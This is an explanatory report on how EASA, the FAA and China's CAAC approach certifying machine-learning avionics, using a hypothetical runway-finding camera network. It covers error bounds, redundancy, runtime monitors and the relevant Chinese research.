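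Bezzecchi and colleagues expect developers to meet the objective with a mixture of extensive testing and theoretical analysis. The EU research project Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) examined practical methods for doing this and for checking data completeness and robustness. In 2024, EASA was counting on MLEAP to help complete its list of acceptable methods. The agency's 2026 summary of the project covers the topics studied but not which methods worked, so a developer can't learn from it how to satisfy LM-04.

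### Robustness, hardware and use in flight

A robust network gives nearly the same answer when the image changes slightly. The developer could add glare, raindrops or worn paint to the test images and measure how far the predicted corners move. It should check the worst cases as well as the average, because an average shift of one pixel may hide an image in which the network mistakes a neighboring taxiway for the runway.

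The developer then has to move the network from the computers that trained it to a much smaller computer in the aircraft, which often means storing its weights less precisely. EASA wants the developer to document every such conversion and show that it did not degrade the model's behaviour. Running the same images through both versions would show whether it did. If the corners usually differ by 0.3 pixels between versions but by 12 in dim light, the original network's test results don't apply to the converted one. If the developer later changes the processor, it must analyse which objectives it has to meet again.

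EASA also expects the system to record data for monitoring and accident investigation. Performance can decline in service even if the network doesn't change, for example if the camera lens gets scratched. The software could compare the network's output with the aircraft's satellite position and remove the guidance when the two disagree.

The pilot also needs a way to judge the guidance. EASA calls this operational explainability, and for the runway finder it could be as simple as drawing the network's outline of the runway over the camera image. A pilot who was checking the image would then see at once that the outline was around the taxiway. But many pilots will have stopped checking after 500 correct approaches, and EASA accepts that putting a human in the loop is not enough by itself.

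### How far EASA's rules have got

EASA's concept papers are guidance. It published the first in 2021 for Level 1 systems and added Level 2 in the 2024 edition. Until EASA has rules, it applies the papers' objectives to individual projects through special conditions and similar documents. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of 2025.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which would turn much of this guidance into detailed specifications with accepted ways of meeting them. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the notice addresses AI assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven AI. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, including the runway finder.

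EASA promised a second notice in 2026 to apply these general requirements to particular areas of aviation. On 10 September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described that notice as a future step, and EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on the first. Until the second notice is published, the runway finder's developer can know EASA's general requirements but not exactly how they will fit into the certification rules for aircraft.

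The delay to the EU AI Act gives EASA more time to finish its rules. EASA wrote the first notice in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements do not apply directly to aircraft makers, but Article 108 requires the aviation rules to take them into account. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. A developer who applies now gains little from the delay, because special conditions are based on aviation law.

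Meanwhile, the guidance has moved ahead of the rules. EASA (2026) released proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June, for comment until 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules). These additions would matter to the runway finder's developer mainly if the developer wanted to land aircraft without a pilot.

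### The FAA starts from projects

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, starts from the agency's existing rules, which require aircraft equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. The FAA expects these requirements to be adequate for learned components, because they don't depend on how the software was made. The industry lacks an accepted method of showing that a neural network meets them.

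The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which is frozen before it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. A developer can assess each version of a frozen runway finder before release. If the network adjusted itself after every landing, nobody could check each version, so the safety argument would have to cover the learning process as well. The FAA gives learning AI lower priority and expects it to remain a research problem for more than three years.

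The FAA wants developers to begin with uses where a mistake does little harm, and to move to riskier ones as they and the agency gain experience. It also tells them to treat AI as a tool that can do an autopilot's work but can't be a copilot, because responsibility has to stay with people and companies.

For each project, the FAA and the applicant agree on the required evidence in an issue paper, which records how to handle a question that existing guidance doesn't settle. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, obtained one for a function that recommends a cruising altitude. The function uses a small neural network in place of a slower conventional calculation. It has assurance level D because the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA approved the resulting method of compliance.

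That precedent is of limited use for the runway finder, because Collins had a conventional algorithm that could supply the right answer for comparison. Testing such a function with five inputs, in every combination of 20 values each, would take 3.2 million cases, which a computer can check. There is no conventional formula for what a runway looks like, and no one can check every possible photograph of one.

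The FAA has also given industry a list of characteristics that a developer should turn into requirements and test on the deployed system. Bezzecchi and colleagues report six:

| Characteristic | What it could mean for the runway finder |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the network's corners match the surveyed corners in the data |
| Behaviour | What it does with a runway inside its stated conditions, and with a motorway or a snowy field outside them |
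| Expected error | How large its errors are likely to be on new approaches |
| Level of confidence | How statistically reliable its answers are |
| Sensitivity | How far the corners move when glare or rain changes the image |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover the runways, light and weather in which it will work |

Most of this overlaps with what EASA asks for. The roadmap also identifies innocuity as the largest challenge for AI. Innocuity means that anything a system does beyond its intended function causes no unacceptable harm. For example, a runway finder may pass every test on real runways and still outline a motorway.

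The FAA planned to draft a policy statement and a memo on machine learning by the end of 2024, and to issue papers on settled positions for particular uses in early 2026. None of these documents, nor a revised roadmap, appears to be public. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September 2026, but the agency may have issued a final document or shared one only with applicants.

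Congress is considering a more general remedy for the FAA's reliance on issue papers. A bill published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have the agency create stable policy, where practicable, on subjects that issue papers commonly address. The bill covers the certification of new kinds of aircraft, such as electric air taxis, and does not single out machine learning. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reported bipartisan support in both houses in August.

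### The joint standard

Both agencies have been waiting for a standard that a joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, has been writing since 2019. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Both agencies accept an earlier standard, DO-178C, as a way for software to comply with their rules, and Bezzecchi and colleagues hope the new one will play the same role for machine learning.

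SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the first edition as limited to models that are trained by supervised learning and do not adapt in service, at assurance level C or below. That edition does not cover cybersecurity or human factors, so it would not settle how the runway finder should present its guidance to the pilot.

Its main new idea is the machine learning constituent, which groups a model with the data processing it needs to run. For the runway finder, the constituent would include the network and the software that crops and brightens each image. The software that turns corners into guidance could stay under DO-178C. This boundary matters because a network can work correctly on properly cropped images but fail when the cropping software cuts off the end of the runway.

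The developer would first write requirements for the constituent, manage its data, and train and verify the model, then implement the model under the existing software and hardware standards. Meeting those standards doesn't by itself show that the implemented model still behaves like the trained one, so the developer has to check this after integration.

The standard, ED-324, is late. An early ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Companion reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027, so the first developers to apply the standard will not have its worked examples.

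The delay affects EASA more directly, because its first notice refers to the draft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried the standard would not be ready in time for its rulemaking.

### Where the agencies disagree

EASA and the FAA differ less in practice than they do in Bezzecchi and colleagues' description, which calls EASA's approach top-down and the FAA's bottom-up. EASA also handles early applicants project by project, and the FAA intends to write general guidance once it has enough experience. The FAA was in the group that helped develop EASA's notice, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

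The two agencies differ more about which evidence should count most. The FAA objects that the draft standard focuses too much on how a developer builds a model and too little on evaluating the model that will fly. The objection has merit, because a developer can follow every procedure and still produce a network that confuses taxiways with runways.

But the 3/n rule limits what tests of the finished network can prove, and the test images may have the same gap as the training data. If neither set contains a runway partly covered by snow, only someone who compares the data with the operational design domain will notice. The FAA accepts part of this argument by requiring data completeness.

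Because EASA writes its objectives first, a company designing a runway finder for Europe can read them before it spends money on data, and its competitors face the same list. But EASA risks writing objectives that nobody yet knows how to meet, and LM-04 may be one of these. The FAA avoids this risk by asking for evidence that a real applicant can produce, at a criticality where a mistake by the agency would do little harm. However, experience with a cruise-altitude adviser is little help in assessing cameras, so the next applicant may have to negotiate much of the evidence again.

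Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer all work for manufacturers, which would pay for any duplicated certification, so they naturally want one process that both agencies accept. In the meantime, they advise developers to prepare for the strictest requirements of either agency. The runway finder's developer would therefore keep the data records EASA wants, starting with the first flight that carries a camera. It can run most of the FAA's tests after the network is finished, but it can't reconstruct missing records of where 100,000 images came from.

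## Putting a learned component before China's aviation regulator

CAAC does not seem to have published anything like EASA's concept papers. Two Chinese-language web searches and one news search on 6 December 2026 returned mostly general AI policy and material on new types of aircraft, and no CAAC airworthiness guidance on machine learning. But none of the results came from CAAC's own website, where it publishes advisory circulars, consultation drafts and notices, so the searches may have missed a relevant document.

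The runway finder's developer can still apply. It would follow CAAC's ordinary certification procedure and negotiate whatever that procedure leaves open.

### The route under CCAR-21

China's regulation on certifying aviation products and parts, *民用航空产品和零部件合格审定规定* (2017, revised 2024), sets out the procedure. It is usually called CCAR-21, and it counts software installed in an aircraft as a part. CAAC can approve some equipment separately, but usually only if there is a technical standard for that kind of equipment, and there probably isn't one for a camera that finds runways. The developer is more likely to seek approval for the runway finder as part of an aircraft.

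If the developer is modifying another company's aircraft that already has a type certificate, it needs a supplemental type certificate for any major change, meaning one that noticeably affects the aircraft's airworthiness. Guidance that a pilot follows close to the ground would almost certainly count as major.

CAAC and the developer first settle the certification basis, the set of requirements the design must meet. It starts with the existing airworthiness rules for that kind of aircraft. If a new or unusual feature makes those rules inadequate, CAAC writes a special condition, which must provide the same level of safety as the existing rules. CAAC consults the public beforehand only when it thinks this is necessary.

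The developer could argue that a neural network doesn't need a special condition. The FAA expects its general requirements for safe, working equipment to be adequate for learned components, and Chinese airworthiness rules closely resemble American ones. If CAAC agreed, the hard questions would be about the means of compliance, the methods an applicant uses to show that it meets a requirement. That might be quicker for the developer, but other companies would learn less from it, because CAAC has published special conditions, while an agreement on means of compliance normally stays between the regulator and the applicant.

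For much of the runway finder, the developer could propose methods that engineers already use, such as DO-178C for the software that turns runway corners into guidance and ARP4761 for analysing how the system could fail. Finding a method for the network is harder, because Dmitriev and colleagues' approach suits assurance level D and the runway finder might require level C even in daylight. If so, the developer would have to propose another method and persuade CAAC to accept it.

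CAAC then inspects and tests the equipment. After showing that the equipment matches its design, the developer needs permission to change anything before CAAC's tests. This prevents the developer from retraining the network without CAAC's knowledge after poor results in its own tests.

If the runway finder were part of a new aircraft, CCAR-21 would generally also require at least 150 hours of flying to show that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable. At two approaches an hour, that comes to 300 approaches. By the 3/n rule, 300 approaches without a mistake would support only a claim that the network fails on fewer than 1% of approaches.

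The developer will find it hard to predict how long this takes. CAAC has 20 working days to decide on an application it has accepted, but the expert technical review, which takes up most of the time, doesn't count towards the limit. CAAC's headquarters handles supplemental certificates for Chinese-made aeroplanes and entrusts those for foreign ones to its regional administrations, so a developer that wants to fit the same camera to a Chinese and an American aircraft could end up negotiating the evidence with two teams. Headquarters writes any special condition in either case.

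### EHang's passenger drone

CAAC has already used this route for an aircraft that its rules were not written for. The EH216-S, made by EHang in Guangzhou, is an electric aircraft with 16 propellers that carries two passengers and no pilot. At least two operators control it from a ground station.

EHang applied for a type certificate on 28 December 2020, and CAAC issued special conditions on 9 February 2022. The conditions were 32 pages long, according to AIN (2022). China later presented an English version to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, which published it as *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022).

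Special conditions usually add requirements to the ordinary rules, but EHang's formed the whole certification basis. Their nine chapters cover general matters, flight performance, structures, design and construction, propulsion, onboard systems, information for the remote crew, data links and the ground station, and an appendix covers maintenance instructions.

Most of the requirements in the special conditions specify a result. For example, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable" and must not follow from a single fault, and the flight controls must not depend on the data link. To show that it met these requirements, EHang had to use methods that CAAC approved, which could include industry standards. The conditions left much of the evidence to be agreed.

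CAAC issued the certificate on 12 October 2023. Under the current version of CCAR-21, applications for such aircraft are valid for three years, after which the applicant has to reapply or extend the application and meet a later version of the rules. EHang received its certificate eleven weeks before that limit would have expired.

The *Type Certificate Data Sheet* (2023) allows the aircraft to fly only by day, no higher than 120 metres above the ground, in segregated airspace, over sparsely populated areas and within sight of the remote crew. The aircraft may not fly in rain, snow or heavy fog. Two operators later received certificates to sell passenger flights at sites in Guangzhou and Hefei, according to 50SKYSHADES's *EHang EH216-S eVTOL Operators Obtain Air Operator Certificates*.

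The public documents do not show whether the EH216-S contains a learned component. The data sheet lists none, and the chapter on onboard systems in the special conditions does not mention machine learning. An aircraft that follows a planned route under human monitoring may not need a trained network. The certificate shows that CAAC can approve a pilotless passenger aircraft, but not that CAAC has a method for assessing a neural network.

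EHang's aircraft must detect and avoid any terrain or obstacle that threatens its safety, and this requirement shows what such a method would have to settle. Suppose a later model used a camera and a trained network to look for power lines. At its top speed in level flight, 90 km/h, the aircraft covers 100 metres in four seconds. CAAC and EHang would have to agree on how far away the network must detect a line, how many lines it may miss, and which backgrounds and weather the test images must include. The requirement specifies none of these. The targets for failures don't cover missed lines either, because a network can overlook a thin cable against a grey sky without malfunctioning.

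### From one design to a class of aircraft

CAAC said in the 2022 paper that it would use its experience with EHang to develop broader standards for passenger-carrying drones. It has since written special conditions for at least two other pilotless aircraft, the V2000CG and the FP-981C, and certified the V2000CG, according to ICAO's *为用于跨境运行的电动垂直起降（eVTOL）动力提升航空器的审定和运行以及不同类别无人驾驶航空器系统的监管框架编制指导材料* (2025).

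CAAC has also drafted a circular, AC-21-AA-2025-XX, on certifying powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and then fly mainly on their wings. Warwick's *China Moves To Streamline EVTOL Certification* describes it as an attempt to simplify approval of electric air taxis. CAAC had already agreed on a certification basis with one maker, Aerofugia. A common starting point would leave later applicants with less to negotiate.

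It is unclear whether the draft circular covers machine learning. It concerns how an aircraft flies, which has little to do with how its software was made, and it would be just as necessary for an air taxi with entirely conventional software. CAAC could eventually write a similar circular for learned components, but if it works as it has with drones, it will probably want experience with several applicants first.

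### What the November 2025 opinions say about safety

CAAC's main policy document on AI is its implementation opinions on "AI + civil aviation". Seetao's *Opinions on the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence and Civil Aviation* (2025) dates the document to 19 November 2025, while SESEC's *China Issued Opinions on Promoting "AI+ Civil Aviation"* gives 5 December. The document lists 42 uses of AI in safety, operations, travel, logistics, regulation, and planning and construction. It calls for the industry to integrate AI into all these areas by 2027. By 2030, the integration should be deep and widespread, and the systems for governing AI and assuring its safety should be gradually improving.

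Much of the opinions' discussion of safety is about using AI to make aviation safer, for example by warning of risks, which is different from showing that the AI itself is safe. Xinhua's *AI与民航融合发展* (2026) reports that the airline group HNA uses more than 1,600 models to predict aircraft faults. If one of them misses a worn part, the aircraft still gets its scheduled inspections, unless the airline has cut them back because it trusts the model. But if a runway finder marks a taxiway as a runway, the pilot may have only seconds to notice.

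SESEC's summary of the opinions does not mention airworthiness. Its most relevant item is a plan for standards on data, algorithm interfaces, performance, testing and certification, which CAAC intends to try out in pilot programmes. "Certification" here might cover equipment on aircraft, but it could equally refer to ground systems such as baggage sorting.

One of the 42 uses does involve the aircraft itself. Seetao describes unmanned cargo aircraft that take off, land and avoid obstacles by themselves on routes to remote areas. Their makers will need CAAC's approval for the designs, so cargo drones may be the first products to fall under both its AI policy and its airworthiness work.

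CAAC's recent statements have focused on subjects other than certification. In *“人工智能+民航”迈向规模化落地* (Economic Daily, 2026), an official from its planning department names data sharing, pilot projects and cooperation as priorities. A planning department wouldn't normally set airworthiness policy, so the article is weak evidence of what CAAC's certification staff are doing.

CAAC has known about EASA's AI work since at least 2022, when its roadmap for "smart" aviation, *智慧民航建设路线图*, cited EASA's AI roadmap among foreign plans. CAAC's roadmap set a 2025 target for airworthiness standards covering avionics that use 5G or BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. The same chapter included plans for demonstration projects for AI and other emerging technologies.

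A new national document on AI safety in transport, GB/Z 265-2026, probably won't settle the matter either, because it is only guidance and CAAC certifies aircraft against its own regulations. A search on 6 December found neither the text nor a summary, so it is unclear whether the document covers aircraft equipment.

### The runway finder, point by point

The table compares what EASA and the FAA have said they want with what an applicant can learn from CCAR-21. "Open" means CCAR-21 has no requirement specific to machine learning on that point, so the developer and CAAC would have to agree on one.

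| Point | EASA | FAA | CAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it will consider | At first, only supervised models trained offline, and none at levels A or B | Low-risk uses first | Open |
| Operating conditions | Developer defines them and derives data requirements from them | Developer tests behaviour inside and outside them | Ordinary operating limits; their link to the data is open |
| Training data | Complete, accurate and correctly labelled | Complete | Open |
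| Training records | Each model version linked to its data and training run | Agreed for each project | Open |
| Performance on new data | A quantified bound | Expected error and level of confidence | Open |
| Small changes in the image | Evidence of robustness | Sensitivity tests | Open |
| Move to the aircraft's computer | Every conversion documented and shown to be harmless | Tests on the deployed system | Equipment must match its design; comparison with the trained model is open |
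| Use by the pilot | Enough explanation to judge the output | Agreed for each project | Ordinary cockpit requirements; the rest is open |
| Monitoring in service | System records data for monitoring and investigation | Agreed for each project | Ordinary fault reports; the rest is open |

Even on an open point, CAAC could ask for everything on EASA's list and more. The developer might therefore propose EASA's list as its means of compliance, since it will need most of that evidence for Europe anyway.

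With its 60 held-out runways, the developer can at best claim a failure rate below 5%. If CAAC wants the figure below 1%, the developer needs 300 runways, so it has to film another 240. EASA doesn't set the percentage in its guidance either, but it does tell developers from the start that they will have to state and defend one.

The ordinary rules are most likely to fall short in monitoring. Under CCAR-21, a company that holds a design approval must collect and analyse faults, and report 13 kinds of event within 48 hours of confirming them. The list includes fires, engine failures and faulty airspeed instruments. It does not include cases where a working network outlines a taxiway instead of a runway, although a few such reports could be the first sign that the network has a problem with a particular kind of airport. CAAC could close this gap with a special condition requiring the developer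 to report serious misidentifications.

### Is it reasonable to decide case by case?

The best argument for CAAC's approach is that it lets the agency approve technology earlier than planned. The 2022 roadmap listed passenger-carrying drones as something to explore by 2035. CAAC certified one in 2023 because it could write requirements for a single model and restrict where it flew.

The same method could work for the runway finder. CAAC might approve it for daylight use on 40 named runways that the developer had filmed. How the network performs on runways it has never seen would then largely stop mattering, but how it performs with new markings or unusual light would still matter. EASA could accept a similarly narrow use, but under its guidance it would still ask for a bound on generalisation, whereas CAAC can leave out a requirement that adds little in a particular case.

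Applicants must start work before they know what CAAC will require. EHang waited more than 13 months between applying and receiving its special conditions. During that time, an aircraft maker can work on motors and structures, and can often repeat a test if the requirements differ from what it expected. But the runway finder's developer has to collect its data early. If it films runways for a year without recording the aircraft's exact position, and CAAC then asks how it checked the labels, it may have to film them again.

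Case-by-case decisions can also treat similar applicants differently. One team might ask for 60 unfamiliar runways and another for 300, and neither developer would know about the other. Publishing the special conditions would only partly solve this, because EHang's left the means of compliance to be agreed. CAAC would also need to publish a summary of the evidence it accepted, without the applicant's commercial secrets.

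The FAA also decides project by project, but developers can use its list of characteristics to plan their data collection before the first meeting. CAAC could publish a similar list and still decide case by case. Even two pages on the data records and test results it expects would spare the first applicants much guesswork.

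## Chinese research on proving airborne machine learning safe

Chinese researchers are working on several questions that CCAR-21 leaves open. Much of the work comes from the Civil Aviation University of China (CAUC) in Tianjin, which has a laboratory for airworthiness certification technology. The university is under CAAC, and one of its papers acknowledges funding from a civil aviation fund that CAAC runs with China's national science foundation. CAUC researchers have also written with engineers from Beihang University in Beijing and from the Shanghai design institute of COMAC, the state-owned airliner maker. These ties may help the researchers' ideas reach CAAC, but their papers are academic proposals, and an applicant can't learn from them what CAAC will accept.

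Three of the papers address different parts of the problem. Dong Lei's group describes a certification process, Ma Zan's group calculates a failure rate for a network, and Ding Shuiting's group proposes rules under which such a rate could count as evidence.

### A process built largely on EASA's

In *Research progress of AI-based avionics system certification for airworthiness compliance*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that no AI avionics system had yet passed airworthiness certification. They list 17 possible uses and rate how serious a failure would be in each. They rate failure as catastrophic for seven uses, including visual navigation on a highly autonomous aircraft. They rate a failure of cockpit voice control as major, and a failure to predict equipment faults as having no safety effect.

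Their process has four parts:

1. A trustworthiness analysis examines matters such as human oversight, transparency and accountability, and turns them into requirements.
2. A safety assessment defines the operational design domain, analyses the hazards and gives each component an assurance level.
3. Risk mitigation adds monitors and backups, on the assumption that the network will sometimes be wrong.
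4. Certification activities produce the evidence, through learning assurance, explainability analysis, formal methods, testing and possibly a form of licensing.

Much of this comes from EASA, including the autonomy levels, the trustworthiness checklist, the safety assessment steps and the W-shaped learning assurance process. A developer who followed it would therefore produce much of the evidence EASA wants.

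The licensing idea comes from NASA work published in 2015. An AI system would earn approval somewhat as a pilot does, after perhaps hundreds of thousands of hours in simulators and thousands in the air. Dong and colleagues like the focus on performance rather than paperwork, and expect it to make approving revised systems cheaper. But by the 3/n rule, 300,000 hours without a serious failure support only a claim of fewer than one such failure per 100,000 hours. Examiners can license human pilots after far less flying because they know a lot about how people learn and make mistakes, but they have no comparable experience with neural networks.

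Dong and colleagues also offer a practical checklist for developers, who should define when training stops, protect the data from tampering and measure how much of the input space their tests cover. The checklist gives no figures, so the runway finder's developer still couldn't tell whether 60 unfamiliar runways were enough.

### Giving the network a failure rate

Aircraft engineers normally calculate failure probabilities for hardware but not for software. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that software standards omit such figures by design and instead require more rigorous development where failures would be worse. This makes it hard to account for a neural network's ordinary mistakes when calculating how often the whole system will fail.

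In *Safety assessment for airborne CNN classifier based on conditional Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, Ma, Bai and colleagues (2024) propose a way to account for a neural network's errors in ARP4761, the aviation industry's usual safety assessment process. Their example is a module that uses a convolutional neural network, a type best known for classifying images, to recognise interference with satellite navigation signals. They calculate an upper bound on the network's error rate, combine it with the reliability of the hardware, and use the result in the assessment.

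They also change how the network is trained. Ordinary training minimises a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes, because the number itself changes in jumps as the weights change and can't be minimised directly. The conditional Gaussian technique makes the weights random so that, once the earlier layers are fixed, the network's final scores follow a bell curve. The chance of a mistake then changes smoothly, so training can reduce the bound directly.

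Ma and colleagues report a tighter error bound than they get from standard PAC-Bayes or from the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, an older measure of model complexity. Improving on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bound is not difficult, because for large networks it is often above 100%.

### How a PAC-Bayes bound works

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on the true error rate that holds with a stated level of confidence. The developer can calculate it from the training images.

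Before training, the developer chooses a prior, a probability distribution over possible networks. For example, the prior might centre each weight on a starting value and add random noise of size σ. Training produces a second distribution, the posterior, centred on the trained weights. The bound applies to the average error of networks drawn at random from the posterior.

The bound includes a penalty for how far training moved the posterior from the prior, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the prior gave equal weight to H networks and training picked one, the KL divergence would be ln H. For the million-weight network in the EASA example, ln H is about 5.5 million, which made the bound useless.

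Adding noise makes the penalty much smaller. If both distributions have noise of size σ, KL equals the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². A KL of 50 therefore means a distance of 10σ, or about 0.01σ per weight in a network with a million weights. The network has to keep working with noise about a hundred times larger than the change that training made to a typical weight. Meeting this requirement is more realistic if the developer first trains the network on separate images and centres the prior on the result.

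For n independent images and an accepted chance δ that the bound is wrong, a common form is

true error ≤ measured error + √[(KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

Suppose n is 10,000, KL is 50, δ is 0.05 and the measured error is 1%. These figures are illustrative, not results from Ma and colleagues. The logarithm is 8.3, so the margin is √(58.3/20,000), or 5.4 percentage points, and the bound is about 6.4%. If KL were 5,000, the bound would be 51%.

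The square root makes the formula simpler but looser. The more exact version gives about 2.5% for the same figures, which is still slightly worse than the 2.2% from 10,000 held-out images in the EASA example. PAC-Bayes is attractive mainly because the developer doesn't have to keep those images out of training, which matters when data are scarce.

Requiring more confidence raises the bound only slightly, from 6.4% to about 7.2% when δ is reduced from 5% to one in a billion. The number of images affects the bound much more. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 31 million independent images, even if KL stayed at 50.

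The bound also doesn't directly cover the single frozen network that a developer would install in an aircraft. The survey *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) describes PAC-Bayes in terms of a weighted majority vote among many models. The vote's error can be up to twice the models' average error, so 6.4% would become 12.8%. If the aircraft carries one fixed network instead, the developer needs separate evidence that it performs as well as the random networks.

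### From errors per image to failures per hour

Aviation's limits on the probability of failure are per flight hour. For a large airliner, they are usually one in 1,000 for a minor failure, one in 100,000 for a major one, one in 10 million for a hazardous one and one in a billion for a catastrophic one. An error rate of 6.4% per image can't be compared with these limits until someone works out how image errors lead to failures.

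The runway finder's 6.4% error rate per image does not determine how often it would mislead a pilot, because that also depends on how the errors are distributed. The network processes about 600 images in a one-minute approach. Suppose only 20 wrong images in a row, or two seconds of bad guidance, would mislead the pilot. If the errors were independent, this would happen in fewer than one approach in 10²¹. If they all came from a few difficult runways, the network could be wrong throughout one approach in 16. With one approach per flight hour, this rate is 6,400 times the limit for a major failure and 64 million times the limit for a catastrophic one.

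Pai does this conversion for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches the sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. Under the safety assessment, the system may miss a sign in at most two of every 10,000 taxi operations. According to the binomial distribution, the system meets that limit if the network misses the sign in up to about 12% of images. If the network missed it in 6.4% of images, the system would miss the sign in about three operations per million.

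This calculation holds only if the misses are independent. If one sign in 1,000 were so dirty that the network missed it in all 12 images, the system would fail at least ten times in 10,000, five times the limit, but the average miss rate per image would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. A developer therefore has to measure how often errors occur together as well as how often they occur.

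### What redundancy and monitoring can add

Suppose the runway finder's errors do cluster, so that it gives wrong guidance on 6.4% of approaches. If the system used several networks and misled the pilot only when all of them were wrong, eight networks that failed independently would bring the rate below one in a billion. But if one failure in a hundred had a cause that made every network fail, such as snow-covered markings missing from the training data, adding networks could never bring the rate below 0.064%, which is 64 times the limit for a major failure.

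In a newer study from Ma's group, *Robustness design and analysis of airborne visual perception*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed and combined three object detectors with different strengths, one of them aimed at small objects, and adjusted the weight given to each. At one standard of accuracy for locating objects, the combination improved average precision (the share of detections that are correct) by at least 11.36% over a single network. Average recall (the share of real objects found) improved by at least 2.06%. The smaller gain in recall may mean that the detectors often miss the same objects, although the way the system combines their outputs also affects recall. All three detectors are based on the same YOLO design, so their errors are probably not independent.

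A monitor can catch more errors if it uses different information from the network. Dong and colleagues describe runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks the network's inputs and outputs and switches to a simpler backup when something looks wrong. The runway finder's check against satellite position would probably catch an outline drawn around the wrong runway, but not if interference had also shifted that position. Ma's interference classifier could therefore become part of the safety argument for the camera.

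To reduce a 6.4% failure rate to one in 100,000, the monitor could miss only one network failure in 6,400. Under the 3/n rule, the developer would have to show that the monitor caught 19,200 independent failures without missing any. Collecting that many would take about 300,000 approaches, so the developer would probably have to create most of the failures artificially and then show that they resembled real ones.

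The monitor may itself be a trained model. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, by Farid, Snyder and colleagues, uses PAC-Bayes to bound how often such a monitor misses a failure and how often it raises a false alarm. If the monitor misses at most 5% of the network's failures, the rate of undetected failures is at most 5% of 6.4%, or 0.32%. This calculation doesn't assume independence, because the 5% refers only to cases in which the network fails. The result is still 320 times the limit for a major failure. If each bound has 95% confidence, the developer can be only 90% confident that both hold.

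Detecting a failure is useful only if the aircraft has a safe alternative. A crew that loses runway guidance can usually climb away and try again, but a pilotless air taxi low on battery may not be able to, which would make false alarms dangerous.

### Checking every case, or searching for the bad ones

Formal verification proves mathematically that a network behaves correctly across a whole region of possible inputs, while a test image covers only one. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) therefore proposes using such proofs to improve PAC bounds. But verification becomes much harder as networks grow.

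Some aircraft functions are simple enough to check completely. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied two simplified collision-avoidance systems whose correct answers were already in large tables. They trained networks to reproduce the tables, checked every answer against them, and stored the networks' mistakes in a smaller table that the system checks first. The best network designs reproduced at least 97% of the data, and the smaller table corrected the rest. The combined system matched the original table at every point and used far less memory, almost a thousand times less in one case.

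This method doesn't work for the runway finder, because nobody has a table of correct answers for all possible images. Even for grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. For collision avoidance, the guarantee covers only the points in the table. An aircraft will usually be between those points, so the developer must also justify how the system rounds its position to the nearest one.

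Chinese researchers have made progress on verifying how systems move. 杨, 曾 and colleagues (2025) generate barrier certificates in *基于 PAC 学习的组合式概率障碍证书生成*. These are mathematical boundaries that a system starting in a safe state should not cross, and here they hold with a stated probability rather than with certainty. The group verified all 11 systems it tested. The method might show that an aircraft stays on a safe path when its guidance is correct, but not that a camera network recognises the runway.

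A developer that can't check every case can search for those most likely to cause a failure. Ma, Bai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety assessment for airborne intelligent avoidance system based on Bayesian Optimization* for a drone that had learned by trial and reward to avoid other aircraft. After each simulated encounter, their program updated an estimate of where the drone would fail. It then chose the next encounter to explore uncertain areas, refine the boundary between safe and unsafe cases, or sample known failures. With few simulations, this method gave more precise failure estimates than random or evenly spaced tests.

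The method suits encounters that a few numbers can describe, such as distance, angle and speed. It is less suited to camera images, which can vary in thousands of ways. The accuracy of its estimate also depends on how closely the simulated drone behaves like the real one.

The Chinese work on data coverage may be more useful for cameras. In their study of three detectors, Ma and colleagues built the dataset from the operational design domain and used a measure of image similarity to make the training and validation sets more independent. The similarity measure helps keep nearly identical video frames from appearing in both sets, but it can't add conditions that are missing from the images.

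### Rules based on the safety result

A developer with a convincing failure rate would still need rules that accept it. Ding, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Research on airworthiness technology and standards for low-altitude equipment*, argue that regulators update traditional rules too slowly because they tend to patch them after accidents. They cite the 2009 landing on the Hudson River, when birds disabled an airliner's engines. The FAA added a related engine test in 2023, 14 years later. Ding, Qi and colleagues also consider case-by-case approval of new aircraft inefficient and not rigorous enough.

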